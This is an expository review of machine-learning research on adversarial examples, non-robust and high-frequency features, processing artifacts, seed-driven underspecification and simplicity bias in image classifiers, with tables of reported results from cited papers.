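Many researchers had treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or by chance patterns in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations in these examples often work by changing image features that really do predict the label.

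They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

over the labelled images. It is also robust if it stays useful when an opponent makes the most damaging small change δ to every image:

average of [ lowest possible y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

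The trace in the dog dataset is useful but not robust. If f is +1 for a picture with the trace and −1 for a picture without it, the first average is 1, the highest possible value. But changing each pixel by no more than two levels can erase the trace from a picture of a dog or add it to a picture of a kitchen, so the second average is −1. A dog's outline can be both useful and robust, because changes that small leave it intact.

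To find out whether networks learn features of this kind from ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which little else could help a network predict the correct class. They first trained an ordinary network. Then they chose a new class for each training picture and adjusted the pixels slightly until the network assigned the picture to that class. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until the network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still plainly see a dog. They trained a new network on the altered pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

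In one version of the experiment, the new class was random for each picture, and in the other it followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test pictures from CIFAR-10 and from a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
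| Altered pictures, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who studied the altered pictures and believed the labels would learn nothing useful about cats. The new network learned to associate some faint pattern with "cat". Since nobody had altered the test pictures, this could help it recognise real cats only if ordinary photographs of cats contain the same pattern. If the pattern had been a quirk of the first network, or a coincidence in its training pictures, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which would give 10% on CIFAR-10.

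In the fixed-rule version, as in the dog dataset, the labels fit two rules. A network can reproduce them by recognising the dog and answering "cat", or by using the faint pattern. Every ordinary test picture is then a conflict image, on which the first rule is always wrong. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the network often followed the faint pattern instead of the visible animal. This version also rules out another explanation that the other version left open, which is that the alterations might have made the dogs look very slightly more like cats. Gabriel Goh, a machine learning researcher, found that a network can get a small amount of accuracy from that resemblance. With a fixed rule, the visible features favour the wrong answer so strongly that the resemblance couldn't explain the result.

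In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the faint features instead, using a network trained to resist small alterations. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and changed its pixels until the network's features for it matched those for the training picture. The resulting picture kept the features the resistant network used, while any others came from the unrelated picture and had nothing to do with the label. A new network trained normally on these pictures had good accuracy and was much harder to fool. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

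Not every adversarial example works like this. The researcher Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a network can't learn anything general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter standard, counting the faint features as useful only if a network can learn good general representations of images from them alone. The result in the table holds despite both objections, because it requires only that some faint patterns predict the labels of new pictures.

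However, the new pictures came from the same collections as the old ones, so a network that had learned processing traces tied to the classes would also pass this test. This is a practical concern because compression and class are weakly linked in ImageNet.

### Fine detail in small pictures

Ilyas and colleagues didn't identify what the faint patterns look like. Wang, Wu and colleagues proposed high-frequency detail as a candidate in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then split each picture into a fine part and a coarse part using the Fourier transform, which expresses a picture as a sum of waves. In their main example, the fine part contains the waves that repeat every 2.7 pixels or less, approximately, and the coarse part contains the rest. To a person, the coarse part looks almost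 like the original, while the fine part looks nearly black.

For some test pictures, the network recognised the fine part correctly but got the coarse part wrong. Wang (2020), a later article of the same title, reported about 600 such pictures out of 10,000. These cases show that a network can use detail people barely see, but the effect was less extreme for most pictures.

Wang and colleagues also trained new networks on only one of the two parts and tested them on complete pictures. A larger radius moves more of the waves into the coarse part.

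| Radius of the split | Trained on the coarse part | Trained on the fine part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All eight networks reached between 94% and 99% accuracy on their training pictures. Wang and colleagues conclude that coarse detail generalises far better than fine detail. But complete pictures look much more like coarse parts than like fine parts, so the networks in the last column faced a severe distribution shift. Testing them on the fine parts of new pictures would have been fairer.

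Wang and colleagues found that after its first pass through the data, a network trained on correct labels could already classify about 40% of the training pictures from their coarsest part. A network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, learned almost nothing from that part. They suggest that training picks up coarse detail first because this reduces the loss fastest, then gradually adds fine detail to reduce what is left. Training gives networks no reason to ignore a useful signal, but the paper stresses that it does not claim networks prefer fine detail, or high frequencies. It also warns that the signal may be specific to one dataset.

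High frequencies only partly explain why classifiers are vulnerable to small alterations. Networks trained to resist such alterations have smoother filters, which respond less to fine detail, but smoothing the filters of an ordinary network made it only slightly more resistant.

### Whichever frequencies separate the classes

*What do neural networks learn in image classification*, the 2023 study of container ships and Siamese cats, tested whether networks favour one end of the frequency range. The researchers generated four artificial datasets, each with four classes of small images. In each dataset, one class contained waves from a single frequency band, ranging from the lowest band in the first dataset to the highest in the last. A ResNet18 learned that class first in all four. The order of learning depended on how clearly a band distinguished the class, regardless of whether the band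 was high or low.

The researchers then trained networks on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they ranked frequencies by how much removing each one raised the loss, then filtered all the test pictures to keep only the top 5%. If the network still recognises the class and also mistakes filtered pictures of other classes for it, those frequencies act as a shortcut.

| Network | Class | Recognised after filtering | Other pictures mistaken for it |
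|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Zebra | 80% | 11.8% |
| ResNet18 | Container ship | 54% | 18.9% |
| ResNet18, trained with altered textures | Siamese cat | 98% | 54.7% |
| ResNet50 | Container ship | 70% | 22.9% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | Container ship | 92% | 24.7% |

Each class had only about 50 test pictures, so the percentages are rough. The frequencies for the transformer came from the ResNet18 in the third row, which suggests that different model designs can exploit the same shortcut. Altering textures in the training images removed the zebra shortcut but created the Siamese cat shortcut, which depends on shape.

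Zebra photographs have unusually strong middle and high frequencies because zebras have stripes, so the zebra shortcut isn't an accident of file handling. The network's only error was treating stripes as enough to identify a zebra, and it classified a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra with 99.8% confidence. The researchers also tested it on pictures of horses, counting "zebra" as the correct answer, and it gave that answer about 3% of the time. Since "zebra" is the wrong label for a horse, this low score is much weaker evidence of a mistake than the zebra-print result.

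### When the fine pattern is the subject

In some tasks, an expert would look at fine detail. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied several such tasks, including 14 classes of tissue seen under a microscope, 27 kinds of fabric and 40 kinds of ground surface. They applied the cosine transform to whole pictures and trained networks from scratch after removing some frequencies from both the training and test pictures. To measure which frequencies a trained network relied on, they also removed one narrow band at a time from the test pictures and recorded the drop in accuracy.

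The networks got most of their accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies, even though higher ones were better predictors. Removing the lowest frequencies forced the networks to use finer detail, and accuracy on ordinary held-out pictures rose by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, where the outline of an object matters more, the gain was only 0.6%. On pictures with artificial fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, the gain was up to 40%.

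Şirin and colleagues describe the low-frequency cues as background features, such as shading and camera effects. In these tasks the evidence from the subject is in the fine detail, so an engineer who blurred every picture to prevent shortcuts would remove that evidence and leave the coarse effects of how someone took the picture.

The study's other texture task, telling photographs from generated images, is harder to interpret because its pictures are sampled from GenImage, where only the photographs are JPEGs. Removing low frequencies may have made the network rely more on compression traces, which would raise its accuracy on held-out pictures without making it a better detector of generated images.

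### Fur and files

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates two kinds of pattern that can make a network easy to fool. One is a small, highly predictive part of something people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The other is a regularity in the dataset that is unrelated to anything people recognise. The paper hypothesises that many non-robust features are of the first kind.

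The dog classifier could use either the fine pattern produced by fur or the one the resizing program left when the files were prepared. Suppose each pattern appears in 99% of the dog pictures and 1% of the others. Both would then be equally accurate on pictures from the same sources, but they would fail under different conditions.

| Change | Fur pattern | Resizing trace |
|---|---|---|
| A website starts resizing every picture | Still predicts "dog", if the detail survives | No longer predicts "dog" |
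| Owners send in pictures of closely clipped dogs | Becomes unreliable | Still predicts "dog", if the files get the same processing |
| Someone photographs a fake-fur coat | May wrongly suggest "dog" | Unaffected |
| Heavy blur | Disappears | Disappears |

The last row shows why a test with blurred pictures can't tell the two apart. Blurring can show that a classifier needs fine detail, but not whether that detail came from the fur or from the program that prepared the files. A more useful test would change the program and keep the same dog photographs, provided that the new processing preserves the fur.

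A classifier that relied on fur alone would mistake many cats for dogs. But dogs will still have fur next year and in photos from other people's cameras, whereas the connection between dogs and the resizing program will last only as long as one team keeps preparing its images the same way.

### Artifacts and the new riddle of induction

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues that the debate about such patterns has got stuck on whether they are signal or noise. He points to a third possibility, which engineers call an artifact. An artifact is introduced by the method of observation and may predict very well without being part of the thing observed. The relabelling experiment showed that some faint patterns help with new pictures, which noise shouldn't do, but those patterns could be artifacts rather than signal.

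A lens flare carries information about where the light in a scene comes from, but the flare is not part of the scene. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal with a sum of waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump, much as a sharpened photograph does at an edge. This overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, reliably shows where the jump is but is misleading about its height. Buckner gives an example from his own experience of cycling through a forest in Germany, where flickering sunlight regularly gave him a visual migraine. He had these migraines nowhere else in the country, so the jagged pattern in his vision predicted that forest perfectly, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

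Buckner leaves open that some patterns people can't see are worth keeping. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor and may see real, strong contrasts in a bird's plumage that looks dull to us. He also describes how AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins at its first competition. He speculates that it may have used patterns spread along the whole protein chain that no person could follow. What counts as an artifact also depends on the purpose. For example, the director J.J. Abrams wanted the hundreds of lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film.

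He connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Call something "grue" if it is green until a certain future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The observations support both statements equally, even though the statements differ about the colour of emeralds after that date. Everyone expects emeralds to still be green then, but it is hard to say why.

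Goodman argued that "grue" seems like an artificial combination of two colours and a date only to people whose vocabulary starts with "green" and "blue". If "bleen" means blue until the date and green afterwards, then for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the artificial word, since it means grue until the date and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that people favour "green" because it is entrenched in their practice, which might be a historical accident. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the more reassuring answer that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive.

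An image network has no such history. Ilyas and colleagues similarly say that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. The dog dataset resembles Goodman's puzzle, with "shows a dog" and "carries the trace" in place of "green" and "grue". No observation can distinguish Goodman's two descriptions until the date arrives, but the team with the dog pictures can tell the two rules apart this afternoon by photographing a dog and skipping the resizing program.

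Buckner proposes three ways to identify artifacts, including cataloguing the different kinds and working out what produces each, as photographers have done for lens flares. Another is to analyse the same data with several different methods and trust a pattern more if all of them find it. Comparing methods could expose an artifact that arises inside one kind of network, but not one that is already in the files. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures relabelled by a fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also most easily fooled by alterations made for the original network, which suggests that different networks find similar faint patterns in the same data. To identify processing traces, comparing datasets from independent sources would be more informative than comparing networks.

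The third is intervention, or whether changing the pattern also changes the thing it indicates. Removing a dog's fur changes the dog, but removing the resizing trace from an image file does not. Similarly, treating Buckner's migraine would change nothing in the forest. Buckner accepts that requiring this kind of control may be too strict for some sciences, which might settle for a pattern that holds in a wide variety of situations.

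### Do larger networks still use fine detail?

A common objection to the older experiments is that they describe old convolutional networks, and that larger networks rely less on high frequencies. One possible mechanism is self-attention, the operation vision transformers use to combine information from distant parts of a picture. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that self-attention weakens high frequencies from layer to layer.

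The main evidence for the reply is the cue-conflict test, which uses pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People choose the shape about 96% of the time. Early ImageNet networks often chose the texture, while a transformer with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87% of the time. But large networks are usually also trained on more data and with newer methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

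Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test's pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which favours texture in a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture. The people in the original experiment also chose their answers from icons showing outlines, which may have encouraged them to look at shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted local shape by cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces.

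| | Accuracy kept without local shape |
|---|---|
| People | 76% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 28% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 65% |

Without texture, the ResNet50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy, so it depended more on local shape than on texture. The models in the second and third rows have the same design, and changing the training method removed much of the difference from people. This is evidence against the idea that the difference is inherent to convolutional networks, or that only greater size can reduce it.

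The 80% figure doesn't mean that fine patterns were unimportant. The researchers found that a smoothing filter with almost the same settings left about half of the high-frequency energy in the pictures. They had also chosen most of the pictures because a ResNet50 classified them with high confidence, and such pictures may stay recognisable with less information.

Other recent comparisons give little support to a simple division between old and new designs. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested how well networks recognise objects from fragments of their outlines. Among networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, convolutional ones averaged 32.5% and transformers 31.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes CIFAR-10 pictures altered so that they lose their texture and keep some of their edges, but a network still gives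 the same answer. The researchers predicted that a transformer would use the remaining edges better than a second convolutional network would. Instead, at all but the weakest alterations, the share of normal accuracy that the transformer kept was 8 to 11 percentage points lower.

Larger networks do not necessarily discard texture either. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), OpenCLIP models, which learn from captions, tend to be more accurate when they are sensitive to both shape and texture. However, Şirin and colleagues found that a CLIP network relied heavily on low frequencies when classifying ground surfaces. The four lowest bands accounted for 14, 8, 15 and 11 points of its accuracy, which fell sharply without them. This fits the claim that such networks depend less on fine detail, but fine detail is the better evidence in this task. Removing the lowest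 few bands barely affected DINOv3, a much larger network that learned without captions.

Visible texture also differs from a processing trace. Shape tests measure whether a network would mistake a boat for a chair because of its surface texture, and a network could pass them and still respond to a two-level change in brightness. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on captions came closest to people in their use of shape, texture and colour. In tests by Ramos and colleagues, caption-trained networks were also among those whose features revealed the most about a picture's JPEG settings.

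## Same training data, different boundaries

Two networks trained on the same labelled pictures can still classify a new picture differently. In many of the earlier comparisons, the networks also differed in design or training data, so it was hard to isolate why their classifications differed. The smallest possible change is to the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator and so determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training pictures.

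### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much larger image dataset, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. The fine-tuning runs differed only in their seeds and in how the researchers set the starting weights.

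The researchers then gave both groups two stress tests, which check for behaviour that ordinary held-out data can't reveal. One was ImageNet-C at its strongest level of damage, and the other was ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between networks in percentage points.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
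|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet-50s would be about half a point apart on held-out pictures and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. The held-out scores did little to predict which networks would do well on damaged pictures. The differences between networks were about what chance errors would produce on ordinary ImageNet pictures but larger than that on ObjectNet, so some seeds had produced networks that were systematically better at it.

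But the seed explains only a small part of the failure. Accuracy is 56 points lower on pixelated pictures than on the originals, and all 50 networks share most of that loss. The ImageNet-C results also show only that the networks don't all respond to damage in the same way, not which features each network used.

### What makes a pipeline underspecified

D'Amour and colleagues use the word "pipeline" for the whole procedure that turns training data into a tested model. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data. The pipeline may then return a bad model even if a good one exists, because both score about equally well on its only test.

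They contrast this with what they call structural failure, in which the best model for the training data has to use the wrong feature. Their example is a network that relied on ink marks to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they considered cancerous, and they may have known things the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignored the ink would score worse. In the dog example, this corresponds to the dataset with 100 conflict images and some hard-to-recognise dogs, where using the trace lowers the loss.

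D'Amour and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. Every run should have the same defect if the data force the model to use the wrong feature, but the defects should vary from run to run if the pipeline is underspecified. Variation is good evidence of underspecification, but a lack of variation doesn't rule it out, since every run might learn the same rule even when another fits the data equally well.

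### An unfamiliar camera

The same paper includes a medical case in which the unfamiliar feature was the camera. The researchers trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. All ten started from the same network, pretrained on ImageNet, and differed only in the random starting weights added for the new task. They then tested the networks on photographs from the camera types in the training data and from one new type.

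They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. The ten networks' AUCs varied more on pictures from the new camera type than on the standard test set. There were only 287 test pictures from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, and a smaller test set produces more variation by itself. Even with test sets of these sizes, chance would produce such a large difference in variation less than 1% of the time.

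Two of the networks also gave probabilities of disease that were about equally reliable for each of the four familiar camera types, but one was much more reliable than the other for the new type. A hospital choosing between them using its existing photographs would have had no reason to prefer either. The study doesn't establish what about the new camera caused the difference. Its internal processing is one candidate, as the phones that photographed the shampoo bottles show.

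A similar test with ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions gave less clear results. Accuracy on individual skin types seemed to vary more between networks than overall accuracy did, but chance could explain this for most skin types. The exception was type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, with 798 test pictures and a p-value of 0.03. The researchers call these results exploratory, and one p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence when several skin types were tested.

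### The same answers from different clues

Changing the seed samples the models that ordinary training happens to produce. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, instead searched deliberately for different models that fit the same data. They trained several networks at once and penalised any two for responding to the same changes in a picture. For each picture, a network has a gradient, a list of how much its score would change if each input value increased slightly. The penalty for a pair of networks is

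cos²(gradient of network 1, gradient of network 2)

which is 1 if the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles. In the linear dog example, the gradient of the dog rule is (1, 0) and that of the trace rule is (0, 0.5). These are at right angles, so the pair has no penalty, and both rules classify every training picture correctly.

With this method, Teney and colleagues trained three networks to answer questions about photographs. The three gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions, but heatmaps indicated that they relied on different objects in the pictures. In one example, all three answered that a man near a hammer was wearing glasses, but each used different visual clues.

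The result shows that the data allowed several ways of classifying the images, but not that ordinary training would find them. Teney and colleagues added the penalty because, they note, different starting weights don't always produce significantly different networks. They used a second penalty to stop the networks from satisfying the first with meaningless differences, such as sensitivity to changes in isolated pixels that never occur in real photographs. The second penalty could discourage a network from using a preprocessing artifact, unless the images that define what is natural contain the artifact too.

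They conclude that without a further assumption, held-out accuracy can't show which model will do best on different data. The engineers need to supply information missing from the labels, perhaps by collecting test pictures from another source or by deciding that shape should count and background shouldn't.

### Seeds in recent work

Variation between seeds remains a concern, although recent evidence is scattered. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines the problem in medical imaging, where researchers often train one copy each of a new and an old model and report that the new one is better. If two copies of the same model can differ by a statistically significant amount, a significant difference between single copies of two models proves little. The paper uses simulations to estimate how much stronger the evidence for such claims should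 be, but takes its estimates of the variation from earlier studies.

Certified robustness is the share of test examples for which a mathematical proof guarantees that no sufficiently small alteration will change the network's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that it had a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds, and that the best and worst seeds were 83% apart. The paper compares this with a 2021 study by Picard, in which the ImageNet accuracy of 50 networks had a standard deviation of 0.1% and a range of 0.5%.

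Some differences between seeds are noise. The same paper cites a 2023 study by Jordan, who found that seeds with higher scores on one test set did no better on average on a second one. For certified robustness, the correlation between test sets was 96.3% on one dataset and 45.5% on another, so some of those differences are real. But a network can be hard to certify for many reasons, and neither of the recent papers examined which features the networks used. They show that seeds can matter a great deal, but not that the seed determines whether a network learns the concept or a shortcut.

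### Colour before shape

In some cases changing the seed makes almost no difference. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from AI, gives the example of someone who sees several red objects of the same shape and learns that each is a "thneeb", an invented word. They then have to decide whether the next thneeb is an object with the same shape and a new colour or a red object with a new shape. Most people would choose by shape, but Cotra writes that neural networks usually choose by colour.

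The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger repeats the example in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk about advanced AI systems, and says that networks "always" classify by colour. Neither he nor Cotra names an experiment, but two papers describe experiments similar to the example.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used small pictures of simple shapes on a black background. Each picture had a colour, a shape, a size and an orientation, and in the training set any one of these was enough to predict the label. For example, every picture with the first label might show a small red square at one angle. The test set contained all the other combinations, so nearly every picture was a conflict image.

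The researchers scored each network's answers on the full set of combinations four times, using a different cue to define the correct label each time. A network that relies only on colour scores 100% when colour defines the label. It scores 33.3% when shape defines the label, because there are three labels and a third of the pictures of each shape have the matching colour.

The researchers trained a simple network without convolutions, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer, each with ten sets of starting weights. All three relied on colour by far the most, scoring near 100% on it. The simple network and the transformer scored 33.3% on the other cues, so they used only colour. The ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. Results varied little between starting weights. When the researchers left colour out of the set of predictive cues, the networks relied mainly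 on size.

The same pattern appeared, more weakly, with photographs of faces. When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, all three network designs relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But these cues together didn't account for the networks' perfect accuracy on pictures like those in training. Scimeca and colleagues infer that the networks also used some unlabelled cue. It could be anything from hairstyle to a processing trace, and a test of three known cues can't identify it.

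In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used 100,000 pictures combining ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on sets in which two of these features perfectly predicted the label, then checked how well a linear classifier could identify each feature from the networks' upper layers. Colour was much easier to identify than shape, and shape was easier than texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the less easily identified of the two features was harder to identify after training than before, although it predicted the label perfectly.

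This test shows which features a network retains, not which ones determine its answers. It is therefore less direct evidence of a preference for colour than the experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, but colour ranks above shape in both.

"Always" is still too strong. Both experiments used artificial pictures, in which a patch of uniform or simply textured colour is extremely easy to detect. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) cites earlier work that found that networks trained on ImageNet preferred shape over colour. The networks in the two experiments could be consistent with each other because the pictures gave colour such a large advantage.

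### Why the simpler cue wins

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when more complicated ones fit just as well. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Earlier theoretical work gives an approximate upper limit on how often random weights produce a function f:

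P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) is the function's complexity, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. If a is 1, a rule whose shortest program is ten bits longer has a limit 1,024 times lower.

No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so the researchers used the size of the smallest ResNet20 that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. About 1,200 weights were enough for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. Even a network with 273,000 weights couldn't learn orientation. The ResNet20 had preferred the cues in the same order.

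The formula is a limited explanation because it only sets an upper limit on how common a function can be, so a simple function could also be rare, and because it describes random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers therefore tested the effect of training directly. They added random noise to the weights of a network that already followed a particular cue, then trained it again. Colour networks still followed colour after a large amount of noise. As the noise increased, networks that had followed shape, size or orientation gradually switched to colour. The order of the cues by how much noise they withstood was largely the same as before, though shape withstood more than size.

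They also found ways to change a colour network into an orientation network in small steps while keeping the training loss near zero throughout. The network kept using colour for most of the way and switched to orientation only near the end, so an engineer could not have detected the switch from the loss.

Both the dog rule and the trace rule fit every label, so Bayes' rule left the odds between them unchanged. These experiments suggest ways to estimate the starting odds. A team could compare the smallest network that learns the trace with the smallest that learns to recognise dogs. Hermann and Lampinen suggest a quicker method, which is to measure how easily each feature can be identified before training. In their networks, the features that were easiest to identify after training had also been easiest to identify before it. Colour, for example, was perfectly identifiable from a late layer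 of an AlexNet with random weights. Either method needs pictures in which the trace and the dogs vary separately, and a team that had those could add them to the training set instead.

A network can rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one that predicts the label better. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of pictures. One half of each list contained a hard feature that matched the label 90% of the time. Detecting it required combining values that were uninformative on their own, for example by checking whether two values differ. The other half contained an easy feature that a single weighted sum could detect. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, a five-layer network relied on it more than on the hard one, although relying on the hard feature would have made the network more accurate.

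Easy features also lead to more similar networks. Hermann and Lampinen measured how closely pairs of networks matched in which pictures they treated as alike, on a scale where 1 is a complete match. Pairs trained to recognise shapes averaged 0.62, while pairs trained on the harder texture task averaged 0.41. So even when the data don't fully determine a boundary, it may be predictable if one rule is much easier to learn than the others. The maximum-margin calculation for the linear dog classifier is an extreme example, in which the starting weights eventually make no difference.

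### A cropping step that favours texture

Which rule is easier depends partly on how the training code presents the pictures. Hermann and colleagues studied this with cue-conflict pictures, such as a knife with the texture of an elephant. They define shape bias as

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

An ordinary ResNet-50's answers matched the shape in 11.7% of these pictures, the texture in 48.4%, and neither in the rest. This gives a shape bias of 19.5%.

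Random cropping was one suspected cause of the networks' reliance on texture. In this standard training step, the program selects a random part of each picture, covering between 8% and 100% of it, and resizes that part to 224 by 224 pixels. The selection changes each time the picture is used. Engineers crop this way because it improves accuracy on new pictures. But a small crop from a photograph of an elephant may contain plenty of skin and no recognisable outline, so texture predicts the label more reliably than shape does. The researchers compared networks trained on random crops with networks trained only on the centre of each picture.

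| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random cropping lowered the shape bias of all four networks, though nobody had chosen it for that purpose. All four still favoured texture without it, so cropping is only part of the cause. The networks were able to learn shapes. When the researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made of copies of a smaller letter, both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

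Other changes to the training pictures had the opposite effect. Each row of the next table adds a change to those in the rows above it.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Random colour changes | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied to more of the pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% |
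| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The first three rows fit the definition of an underspecified pipeline. Shape bias rises by more than half while held-out accuracy hardly changes, so an engineer comparing accuracies would have no reason to prefer one of these networks over the others. Accuracy falls further down the table, so the same engineer would reject the networks that rely most on shape.

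The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a similar hidden effect. The supplement to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that higher learning rates led to a greater shape bias. Accuracy depended mainly on the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, so an engineer could raise one and lower the other, keeping accuracy about the same while changing which feature the network used.

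Cropping may affect a processing trace quite differently from fur or skin. Enlarging a crop of 8% of a picture to the full input size stretches it about 3.5 times more in each direction than resizing the whole picture would. The scale of a pattern that repeats every two pixels therefore varies with the crop, while fur is recognizable at many scales. This would fit the finding by Stojnić and colleagues that networks were often more sensitive to traces when the usual random changes were left out. Cropping could also make a network rely more on texture and less on compression.

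### Predicting the winner between two features

If some features are consistently easier to learn than others, it should be possible to rank them and predict which of two a classifier will follow. Researchers recently tried this by training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on text in which pairs of features always occurred together. In one case, the first class was code with Spanish text and the second was English prose. When they then tested the model on Spanish prose and code with English text, it sorted these by language, not by whether they contained code.

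They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a single number, its strength. The difference between two strengths predicts the log-odds that the classifier will follow one feature over the other, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts the odds of winning. For example, strengths of 12 and 5 differ by 7, which would mean odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the first feature.

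The researchers checked the ratings by calculating them without one pair of features and then predicting which feature in that pair would win. They were right 92.4% of the time when they retrained the whole model, and 96.5% of the time when they trained only a linear classifier on the unchanged model's features. The two methods ranked the features somewhat differently, so a feature's strength also depends on the training method.

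The strongest features included language and a spelling that replaces letters with digits, both of which are present throughout a passage. Whether a passage contained lies was among the weakest, and making every sentence an outrageous lie didn't overcome a large difference in strength.

These experiments also help explain why the seed matters in some studies and not in others. When two features were nearly equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model used. In about 40% of such runs, the model used neither and gave almost every passage the same label. When one feature was much stronger, the outcome was stable.

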